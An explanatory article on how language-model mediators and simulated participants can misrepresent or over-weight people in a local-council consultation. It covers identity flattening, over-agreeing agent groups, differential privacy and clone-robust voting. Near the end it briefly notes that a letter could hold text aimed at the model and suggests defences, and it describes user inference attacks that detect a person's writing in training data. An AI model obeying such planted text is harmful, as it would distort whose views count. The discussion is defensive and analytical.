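All nine models matched people over 65 poorly. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the people who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model were that old, and suggest that widowed and very religious people may also be hard to recruit as raters. A mediator could have a similar gap, since the Habermas Machine's training data included too few people over 65.

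These models are now obsolete, and their political lean is a poor guide to a current chatbot's. But the same lack of variety appeared again in 2025 and 2026, in Peng and colleagues' digital twins, Ziaei's fine-tuned models and the agents on *Habermolt*.

A mediator is given the residents' letters, so it relies less on its own views than a model that must predict what residents think. It can still add points that no resident made. Bakker and colleagues' mediator, for instance, recommended educating drivers when no participant had suggested it. The council could check for such additions by giving its chatbot the question several times without any letters. A point that appears in those answers and in the group statement, but in none of the letters, probably came from the model.

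### Speaking as a member of a group

If few disabled residents reply, an official might ask a chatbot what disabled people would think of the closure. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this kind of request with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. It compared what members of a group wrote about themselves with what outsiders wrote when imitating a member, and checked which a model's imitation resembled more. The four models, including GPT-4, dated from 2023.

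For questions about what it is like to have a given identity, Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons per identity, applying six measures of similarity to each of the four models. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people, and 23 for white people. On questions where identity was merely relevant, such as immigration, the models were closer to the outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision, but in only 15 for white people. There was no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

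When answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see crowds at the border and added, "My perspectives are rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". An answer like this attributes a person's political views to their eyesight.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that people rarely state their own identity when they write, so text that mentions blindness may well be by a sighted person writing about blind people. Replacing a label such as "Black woman" with a name more common among Black women often brought the answers closer to what Black women had written, though differences remained. This wouldn't help with disability, which a name doesn't reveal.

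The models also gave a narrower range of answers than real group members did. Wang and colleagues say this happens because the training loss rewards more likely text. That explanation seems incomplete, because a model that fitted its training text perfectly would give rare answers as often as they occur in that text.

Some of the variety can disappear afterwards, through a setting called temperature. With temperature T, the model picks a token x with probability

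p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ_z p(z)^(1/T)

where z runs over all the possible tokens. If the model gives "close" a probability of 60% and "stay open" 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves these as they are. At 0.5, "close" rises to 69%, and at 0.2 to 88%. Operators often choose a low temperature for consistency, and a minority's answer then becomes rare without any change to the weights.

Wang and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced the flattening but didn't remove it. Training on human ratings is a likely cause of the flattening that remained, given how little text-davinci-003's answers varied. High temperatures also can't restore views in their true proportions, because they bring all the probabilities closer together. An answer that 1% of people give may become too common, and so may nonsensical answers.

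### Simulated groups that agree too often

Even if each model started with the right opinion, a group of them might not disagree as people do. Shao's replay of 100 human discussions used the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule of the form "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The agents, which each started with one person's answer, were two versions of the same DeepSeek model, one for ordinary chat and one that reasons at length before it answers.

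How often the human groups agreed depends on how silent members are counted, since about a fifth of the people never posted a message. If a silent member's last recorded answer counts, 24% of the groups ended in full agreement. If only people who posted count, 57% did. The agents were almost never silent, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. Of these, 51.1% reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% for the chat agents and 95.6% for the reasoning agents.

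Shao then hid the agents' messages from one another. Full agreement among the chat agents fell from 87% to 31%, so most of that agreement had come from reading one another's messages. Among the reasoning agents, it fell only from 100% to 91%, probably because they could solve this well-known puzzle on their own. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, the reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7% of groups, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

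Telling the chat agents to stay in role reduced their full agreement from 98.7% to 81.7%. Reminding them of their original answer every turn did not reduce it further.

Agents may behave differently on questions of opinion, such as the one about the high street. In a trial with five groups and 20 people discussing AI in hiring, Shao's agents changed their opinions less readily than people did, though five groups are too few to establish a pattern. The council doesn't yet know whether agents will agree too much or too little, so it can't correct a simulated vote by assuming that they always agree too much.

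### Does unusual writing make a model less accurate?

A resident who writes in slang or in a second language may also lose influence because a model misreads the letter. Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, so the simulated election could get their votes wrong.

The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) looked for errors of this kind. The department developed the tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. The tool prompts language models to list the themes in the replies to a consultation. Officials review the list, and the models then identify which themes each reply mentions.

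The evaluation found no evidence that the tool was systematically less accurate for any demographic group it could examine. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* instead reported that the tool was less accurate for some groups, which was the possibility the researchers had set out to test.

The researchers compared the tool's labels with those of human analysts on 3,612 answers to three questions. They calculated an F1 score for the tool's labels on each answer, then tested whether the respondent's age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language predicted that score. Together, these characteristics explained almost none of the variation. Accuracy was slightly lower for people with English as an additional language, but the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was up to three percentage points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity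 respondents than for white respondents, though this result was inconsistent across questions and measures.

This reassurance applies mainly to people who write fairly easily. The respondents came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Only 11 were 70 or over and only seven had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse either group. The smallest category the researchers did analyse had 36 scores. Judging by the reported effect sizes, its average would have a margin of error of at least eight points, enough to hide a meaningful drop in accuracy. The human analysts may also have misread some answers in the same way as the models. The Department for Transport accepts that it can't rule out bias. It cites work by Ashwin and colleagues in which models' errors in labelling interviews varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed, though not in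 a consistent pattern.

As safeguards, the tool leaves demographic details out of the prompts, changes the order of the replies each time the models look for themes, and assigns a theme to a reply only if most of the models agree. Shuffling and voting should reduce random mistakes, but they offer less protection if all the models misunderstand the same slang. Leaving out people's ages also doesn't remove differences in how they write.

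The models' confidence did not help identify their mistakes. The researchers had hoped that a model would give lower probabilities to incorrect labels, but it was almost certain of every label they tested, including those that human reviewers rejected. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could ask people to clarify their preferences when it is uncertain about them. If reward models are as overconfident as these models, the mediator would seldom ask the people whose preferences it had predicted wrongly.

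The demographic test covered only the labelling. A view can be lost earlier, when the models draw up the list of themes, because replies can only be labelled with themes on that list. Without human help, the tool found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had identified. In live consultations, its first list contained 90% of the themes on the final list, after officials had reviewed it. But those officials had seen the tool's list and may have missed some of the same themes.

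For the review, officials read a random sample of replies and add any themes the tool missed. This works well for common views. If 10% of people mention the bus route, a sample of 100 replies will almost certainly include it. If 1% do, there is a 37% chance that nobody in the sample mentions it, and officials would need to read about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of finding it. A council with a few hundred letters should therefore have someone read them all before settling the list of themes.

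## Can one participant dominate the output, and what prevents it?

An official who reads every letter will find the rare views, but may not notice how much one letter has shaped the statement. The obvious danger is length, since A wrote eight times as much as anyone else. A short letter can also dominate the statement if its author sends it several times or writes with unusual confidence.

### How much does one letter change?

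To measure leave-one-out influence, the effect of removing one person's contribution, let P be the model's probabilities for its possible outputs with everyone's text, and P₋ᵢ the probabilities without person i's. One way to write the influence of person i is

Iᵢ = TV(P, P₋ᵢ)

where TV is the total variation distance.

In the earlier example, A wrote the phrase "The high street should" eight times, and the other residents wrote it once each. A and E continued it with "stay open", and the rest continued it with "close". The table gives the best-fitting model's probability of "stay", first with every word weighted equally and then with every resident weighted equally.

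| Whose text is missing | Every word counts equally | Every resident counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 75% | 40% |
| A's | 25% | 25% |
| E's | 73% | 25% |
| B's, C's or D's | 82% | 50% |

In the first column, A moves the answer by 50 points, while E, who holds the same opinion, moves it by two. In the second column, each moves it by 15 points.

Testing a mediator takes more care because it writes a different statement each time. The official could generate 50 statements from all five letters and 50 without A's, then compare how often each batch recommends closure. Even two batches from the same letters would differ a little. With 50 statements in each, the gap would have to reach about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

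A letter can affect the output and still get a low score if another letter says the same thing. Suppose E had also written the phrase eight times, giving "stay" a probability of 84%. Removing A's text alone would lower that by 11 points, because E's would still be there, but removing both would lower it to zero. The council should also try removing groups of similar letters together. A high score can be appropriate, since the statement should reflect a useful new idea such as the resident's proposal for a weekend trial.

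The exclusion test by Bakker and colleagues is the closest to this measure of any tried on a deliberating group, but its result is an average over all participants.

### Counting people instead of words

A pooled-text model's ordinary loss counts every token once, so opponents of closure, who are 40% of the residents, have 75% of the weight. To count every person once, the council can average the loss over each person's tokens before adding the residents together:

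L(θ) = −Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ log p(xᵢₜ | cᵢₜ; θ)

Each of A's words now counts an eighth as much as one of B's, and the best-fitting model gives "stay" a probability of 40%.

The correction won't be exact for every phrase. A resident's weight for a phrase now depends on how often they used it relative to the length of their letter, so someone who repeats a slogan still gains weight for that slogan. If A had written "The high street should" 16 times in the same 2,000 words, A would have a third of the weight for that phrase and "stay" would rise to 50%.

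Very short letters cause the opposite problem. If E had written only "No, keep the buses", those four words would account for a fifth of the loss, and the model would probably memorise them. The council could instead cut every letter at 250 words, but that would remove seven-eighths of what A wrote, perhaps including A's best argument.

A mediator reads the letters in its prompt, so neither the new loss nor the cut to the training text affects it. The council could put a word limit on the form, as Bakker and colleagues did. They capped opinions at 200 words, so their experiments don't show what a mediator would do with one letter of 2,000 words and four of 250.

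The reward model offers some protection. It predicts one set of reactions for each resident, however much that resident wrote, so A gets one vote in the simulated election. But the election only chooses among the 16 drafts, so if A's letter shaped all of them, the other four residents would be voting on versions of A's view.

### When the same thing appears twice

Near-copies can distort an election among drafts even when everyone has one vote. Suppose the residents rank two drafts, one for closing the street and one for keeping it open. Under the Borda count, each resident gives a draft one point for every draft they rank below it, and closure wins by three points to two. If the model then adds a near-copy of the second draft, which everyone ranks just below the original, the original second draft beats closure by seven points to six.

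| | Close | Keep open | Near-copy of "keep open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from each of B, C and D | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from each of A and E | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Keeping the street open now wins, though nobody has changed their mind.

Voting theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Under a clone-proof rule, deleting one clone never changes the result, except that the other may win in its place. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) lists three rules with this property: instant runoff, Ranked Pairs, and the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses. In the example, closure beats each version of the other draft by three to two, so it wins under the Schulze method no matter how many copies the model adds.

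In practice, near-copies are rarely perfect clones, because they stop being clones if even one resident ranks another draft between them. Delemazure proves that with four or more options, all three rules can fail even if only a tiny share of voters separate the pair. The result may change no matter which near-copy the organisers delete.

This problem is probably less serious than it sounds. If one draft beats every other draft head to head, the Schulze method elects it, and deleting a losing near-copy can't change that. Delemazure also examined real votes, including 2,581 sets of rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, each with five people and four statements. The statements were often very similar because the model had written them all from the same opinions. In these rankings, as well as in Scottish local elections and figure-skating contests, the closer two options were to being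 clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under the clone-proof rules.

Copies can also distort a reward model before any election takes place. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study the standard way of learning scores from people's choices between pairs of answers, and prove that adding a near-copy of one answer can shift the scores by a meaningful amount, however close the copy is to the original. Like the Borda count, the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the other answers in the data, so an answer that appears twice counts twice as an opponent.

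Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the range of possible answers it covers. Suppose the answers are three drafts at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line from 0 (keep the street open) to 1 (close it). A draft's weight is the share of the line that lies closer to it than to any other draft, so the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the model adds a near-copy at 0.98, the two drafts for closure have a combined weight of 0.26, up from 0.25. If every draft counted equally, the share for closure would have risen from a third to a half.

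Procaccia and colleagues prove that training with these weights is robust to near-copies, provided each person values near-identical answers almost equally. They illustrate this with descriptions of Paris written by a language model and judged by simulated people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance scored highest until the researchers added near-copies, after which descriptions about art scored highest. With the weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the scores. The researchers built this example to show the problem and make no claim about how often it occurs.

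The council shouldn't use these weights on its residents, because discounting similar texts penalizes a majority, whose members tend to say similar things. B, C and D want the same thing and might write similar letters, so the weights would count the three of them as little more than one person. On the line from 0 to 1, each side would then get about half the weight, and B, C and D would lose their majority.

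The same difficulty arises with letter campaigns. If a council receives ten copies of a form letter, it cannot tell from the text whether ten neighbours each signed one or one person sent them all from ten email addresses. It can only find out by checking who sent them.

### Phrases that stay in the weights

A resident's wording can remain in a pooled-text model even if the resident's opinion has little effect on its answers. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could discover that a particular person's writing was in the training data. The outsider takes a few other texts by that person and compares how probable they are under the model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made them noticeably more probable, the person's writing was probably in the data.

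In their mathematical analysis, the comparison model has learned from everybody except that person. The score is then a kind of leave-one-out influence, measured on the person's own writing. Kandpal and colleagues prove that it is at most

αᵤ × χ²(Dᵤ ‖ D₋ᵤ)

where αᵤ is person u's share of the training text and χ² is a measure of how much that person's writing differs from everyone else's. Someone who writes a lot, or writes unusually, can therefore leave a large trace. Someone who does neither can't.

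The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small model from 2021, on three collections of text. They then measured how often an outsider's test for who had contributed scored a random contributor above a random non-contributor. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 88% for emails from 136 senders at the energy company Enron, 66% for articles from 2,839 news sites, and 56% for comments by 5,194 Reddit users. The Enron group was the smallest, and emails contain names and signatures. A consultation looks more like the Enron collection than the Reddit one because it has fewer people and more personal detail.

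Repeating even a short phrase made people easier to detect. The researchers created artificial users by inserting the same phrase into all of a real user's texts. On Reddit, a ten-token phrase raised the detection figure from 56% to 65%. A resident who ends every letter with the same motto would similarly be easier to detect.

Several common precautions did little. Stopping the training early barely helped, because the test reached 95% of its final strength on the news articles after 5% of the training. Limiting how far any single example could change the weights had no effect, since the artificial users' examples looked much like everyone else's. Removing each site's duplicate articles lowered the figure from 65.7% to 59.1%. Capping each person's text worked better. For artificial users in the news data, the figure fell from 77% with 100 articles each to almost chance level with five. Kandpal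 and colleagues warn that such a cap suits only large collections with many contributors, which the council doesn't have.

These experiments test whether someone can detect a contributor, not whether the contributor sways the model's opinions. They are good evidence that large and distinctive contributions leave the strongest traces in a model, but none of them involved deliberation.

### A limit on any one person's effect

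Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a contribution can change what comes out of a computation. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D the full data, and D₋ᵢ the data without anything from person i. At the level of the person, the procedure satisfies the definition if, for every person i and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₋ᵢ) ∈ S] + δ

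and the same holds with D and D₋ᵢ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 means that no person can raise or lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of 2.72.

In the high street example, A's text tripled the probability of "stay", from 25% to 75%, so ordinary training would break this limit. Counting each resident once reduces the increase to a factor of 1.6, but only for this word. A sentence that only one resident would ever write, such as the one about a husband's stroke, might still become a million times more likely. Differential privacy limits the increase for that sentence too.

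The definition depends on what counts as one contribution. Developers often protect each training example separately. If they cut A's letter into eight passages of 250 words, an ε of 1 for each passage limits the whole letter's effect only to a factor of e⁸, or almost 3,000. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tests methods that give each person the same protection however many records they contributed. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues wrote that such methods did not yet scale to large language models.

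The usual training method computes one change to the weights for each person, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's change, so it is about the same size for five people as for 5,000. The changes that people have in common add up as the group grows, but in a small group the noise obscures them.

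To publish the number of residents who oppose closure with an ε of 1, the council could add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. Among 5,000 residents, that is an error of 0.03 percentage points. Among five, it is 28 points, so a three-to-two split could be published as almost any result. No other method would avoid this problem, because each person's view makes up a fifth of the small group's result, and the privacy guarantee is meant to conceal each person's view.

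Kandpal and colleagues measured part of this tradeoff on the Enron emails, using the weaker form of protection, which covers individual examples. With an ε of 2, their detection figure fell from 88% to 65%, but the model's average loss on new emails rose from 2.43 to 2.77. Even with an ε of 32, which guarantees very little, the final model was worse than one trained ordinarily for a third of one pass through the data.

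Differential privacy also limits the influence of each individual, not of groups acting together. When ε is 1, two residents who act together can shift a probability by a factor of up to 7.4, and ten can shift it by a factor of more than 20,000. The definition sets only a maximum on influence, so a procedure that ignored every letter would satisfy it.

### Confidence and rank

Equal word counts wouldn't help B much if A wrote better. Bakker and colleagues warned of this risk with confident writers but didn't measure it. The council could test for it by rewriting all five letters in the same plain style and comparing the statements generated from the original and rewritten letters. However, the rewriting might lose something, especially from letters in slang or a second language.

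A participant's rank can matter more than how well they write. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) split 96 Koreans into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In an online chat, the groups chose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire. The researchers briefed the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. They also told the junior that the seniors would decide on a bonus, though everyone received the same pay.

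Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a language model joined the chat and questioned the emerging majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors knew that the messages came from an AI but not that they might contain a colleague's objections.

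In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) report that the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time across all conditions, including discussions without AI. They conclude that neither kind of support was enough to change what groups decided. But every group had three seniors and one junior, so a majority vote would also have favoured the seniors. The study therefore can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of numbers, as it could have with groups of one senior and three juniors.

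The juniors' own ratings are more informative. Those who could pass objections through the AI typed more but felt less safe speaking up (3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for juniors without AI) and were less satisfied with the decision. In interviews, several said the group ignored their point once it came from a machine, and a senior agreed: "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors whose AI only raised arguments of its own were more satisfied with the decision than juniors without AI. Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

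A mediator like the Habermas Machine removes some of the social pressure to defer to a powerful participant, because people write in private and see only the group statement. If A owns the largest shop on the street, B doesn't have to contradict A in front of the others. A's letter may still mention the shop, and the council could delete such details before running the model. That would be a mistake if the detail matters, since "as a paramedic" might be the most useful phrase in the consultation.

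### Whose reactions does the model predict?

The earlier raters who trained a mediator's reward model are among the people with the most influence over its statement. If that model predicts B's choice between two drafts reliably but E's no better than chance, E's preferences have no real influence on the result, even though the simulated election includes a vote for E.

Raters also differ in how much they influence the model. Bakker and colleagues dropped ties and pairs of ratings only one point apart, so someone who rated the six statements 1, 1, 1, 7, 7 and 7 supplied nine pairs, while someone who rated them 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 supplied none. This was sensible because small differences in scores are mostly noise, but it left the model with less training data on the choices of people with moderate reactions than on those of people with strong ones.

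As with long letters, developers could fix this by averaging the loss over each rater's pairs before summing across raters, though this wouldn't help a rater who supplied no pairs. They could also give more weight to raters from groups that are scarce in the data.

Participants may also misstate their views on purpose. If a system averages scores, a resident gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel, and if it protects the least satisfied person, a resident gains by claiming to be that person. Rankings remove the advantage of exaggerated scores, though no voting rule removes every reason to misreport. A letter could also contain text aimed at the model instead of the council. Sensible precautions are keeping the letters separate from the model's instructions, having a person read them, and rechecking any letter whose leave-one-out influence is surprisingly large.

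### Does a mediator ignore the odd one out?

Some evidence suggests that the council should worry less about one participant dominating the output than about dissenters being ignored. Jarrett and colleagues observed that their mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest. If that is right, a lone objector can't easily steer the revision, however forceful they are and even if they have noticed a real problem.

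They report this as an observation and give no measurement of how often it happened. It also applies only to critiques, and a mediator might treat the original opinions differently. When a model without fine-tuning wrote one person's critique, that person's predicted agreement fell. The statement could therefore look much the same to an outside judge and still have become worse for the person whose critique was replaced.

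Minorities received extra weight in the Habermas Machine's revised statements, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that minority influence on its winning statements is an empirical finding that holds only on average. The system does not guarantee this influence for a particular group, so A could dominate one consultation and E could disappear from the next while the average stayed the same.

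No experiment on deliberation seems to have deliberately amplified one participant's input and measured the effect. Researchers have tested what happens when a mediator misses someone's opinion or receives a substitute critique, how near-identical statements affect the voting, and how a junior fares against seniors. The evidence on memorised phrases comes from emails, news and Reddit, and the evidence on copies in training comes from simulated judges. The effect of A's long letter on a pooled-text model has only been calculated and still needs checking on a real group. Researchers could easily test a mediator by taking five existing opinions, stretching one to eight times its length without adding an argument, and comparing the statements the mediator writes before and after.

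### When the lone dissenter is right

Every limit on A's influence also limits E's. Suppose E is the only resident who knows that buses can't turn round anywhere else, so closing the street would end the service. A model trained without E's letter might mention the buses in 1% of its answers. Under differential privacy with an ε of 1, adding the letter could raise this to at most 2.7%, so more than 97% of the answers would still leave out a fact that ought to change the decision.

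The limit applies to E even if E is right, because the training procedure can't distinguish a correct claim made by one resident from an incorrect one, so any exception would admit both. Counting each resident once reduces E's influence less, leaving E a fifth of the weight, but that is still a small share for someone who happens to be correct.

The conflict is less severe if the council separates what people want from what they claim is true. It makes sense to count preferences, and to count each person's only once. Counting is much less useful for judging factual claims. If four residents believe that the buses can turn round and E says they can't, the four-to-one vote is weak evidence, particularly if the four have never thought about it.

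The council could therefore ask the model for both the group statement, with every safeguard against domination, and a list of all the distinct factual claims in the letters, even those made by only one person. Each claim would appear with a quotation and the number of people who made it. A's long letter would probably fill much of the list, but that does little harm, because a longer list only takes longer to check. E's claim would appear once, and an official could ring the bus company to check it.
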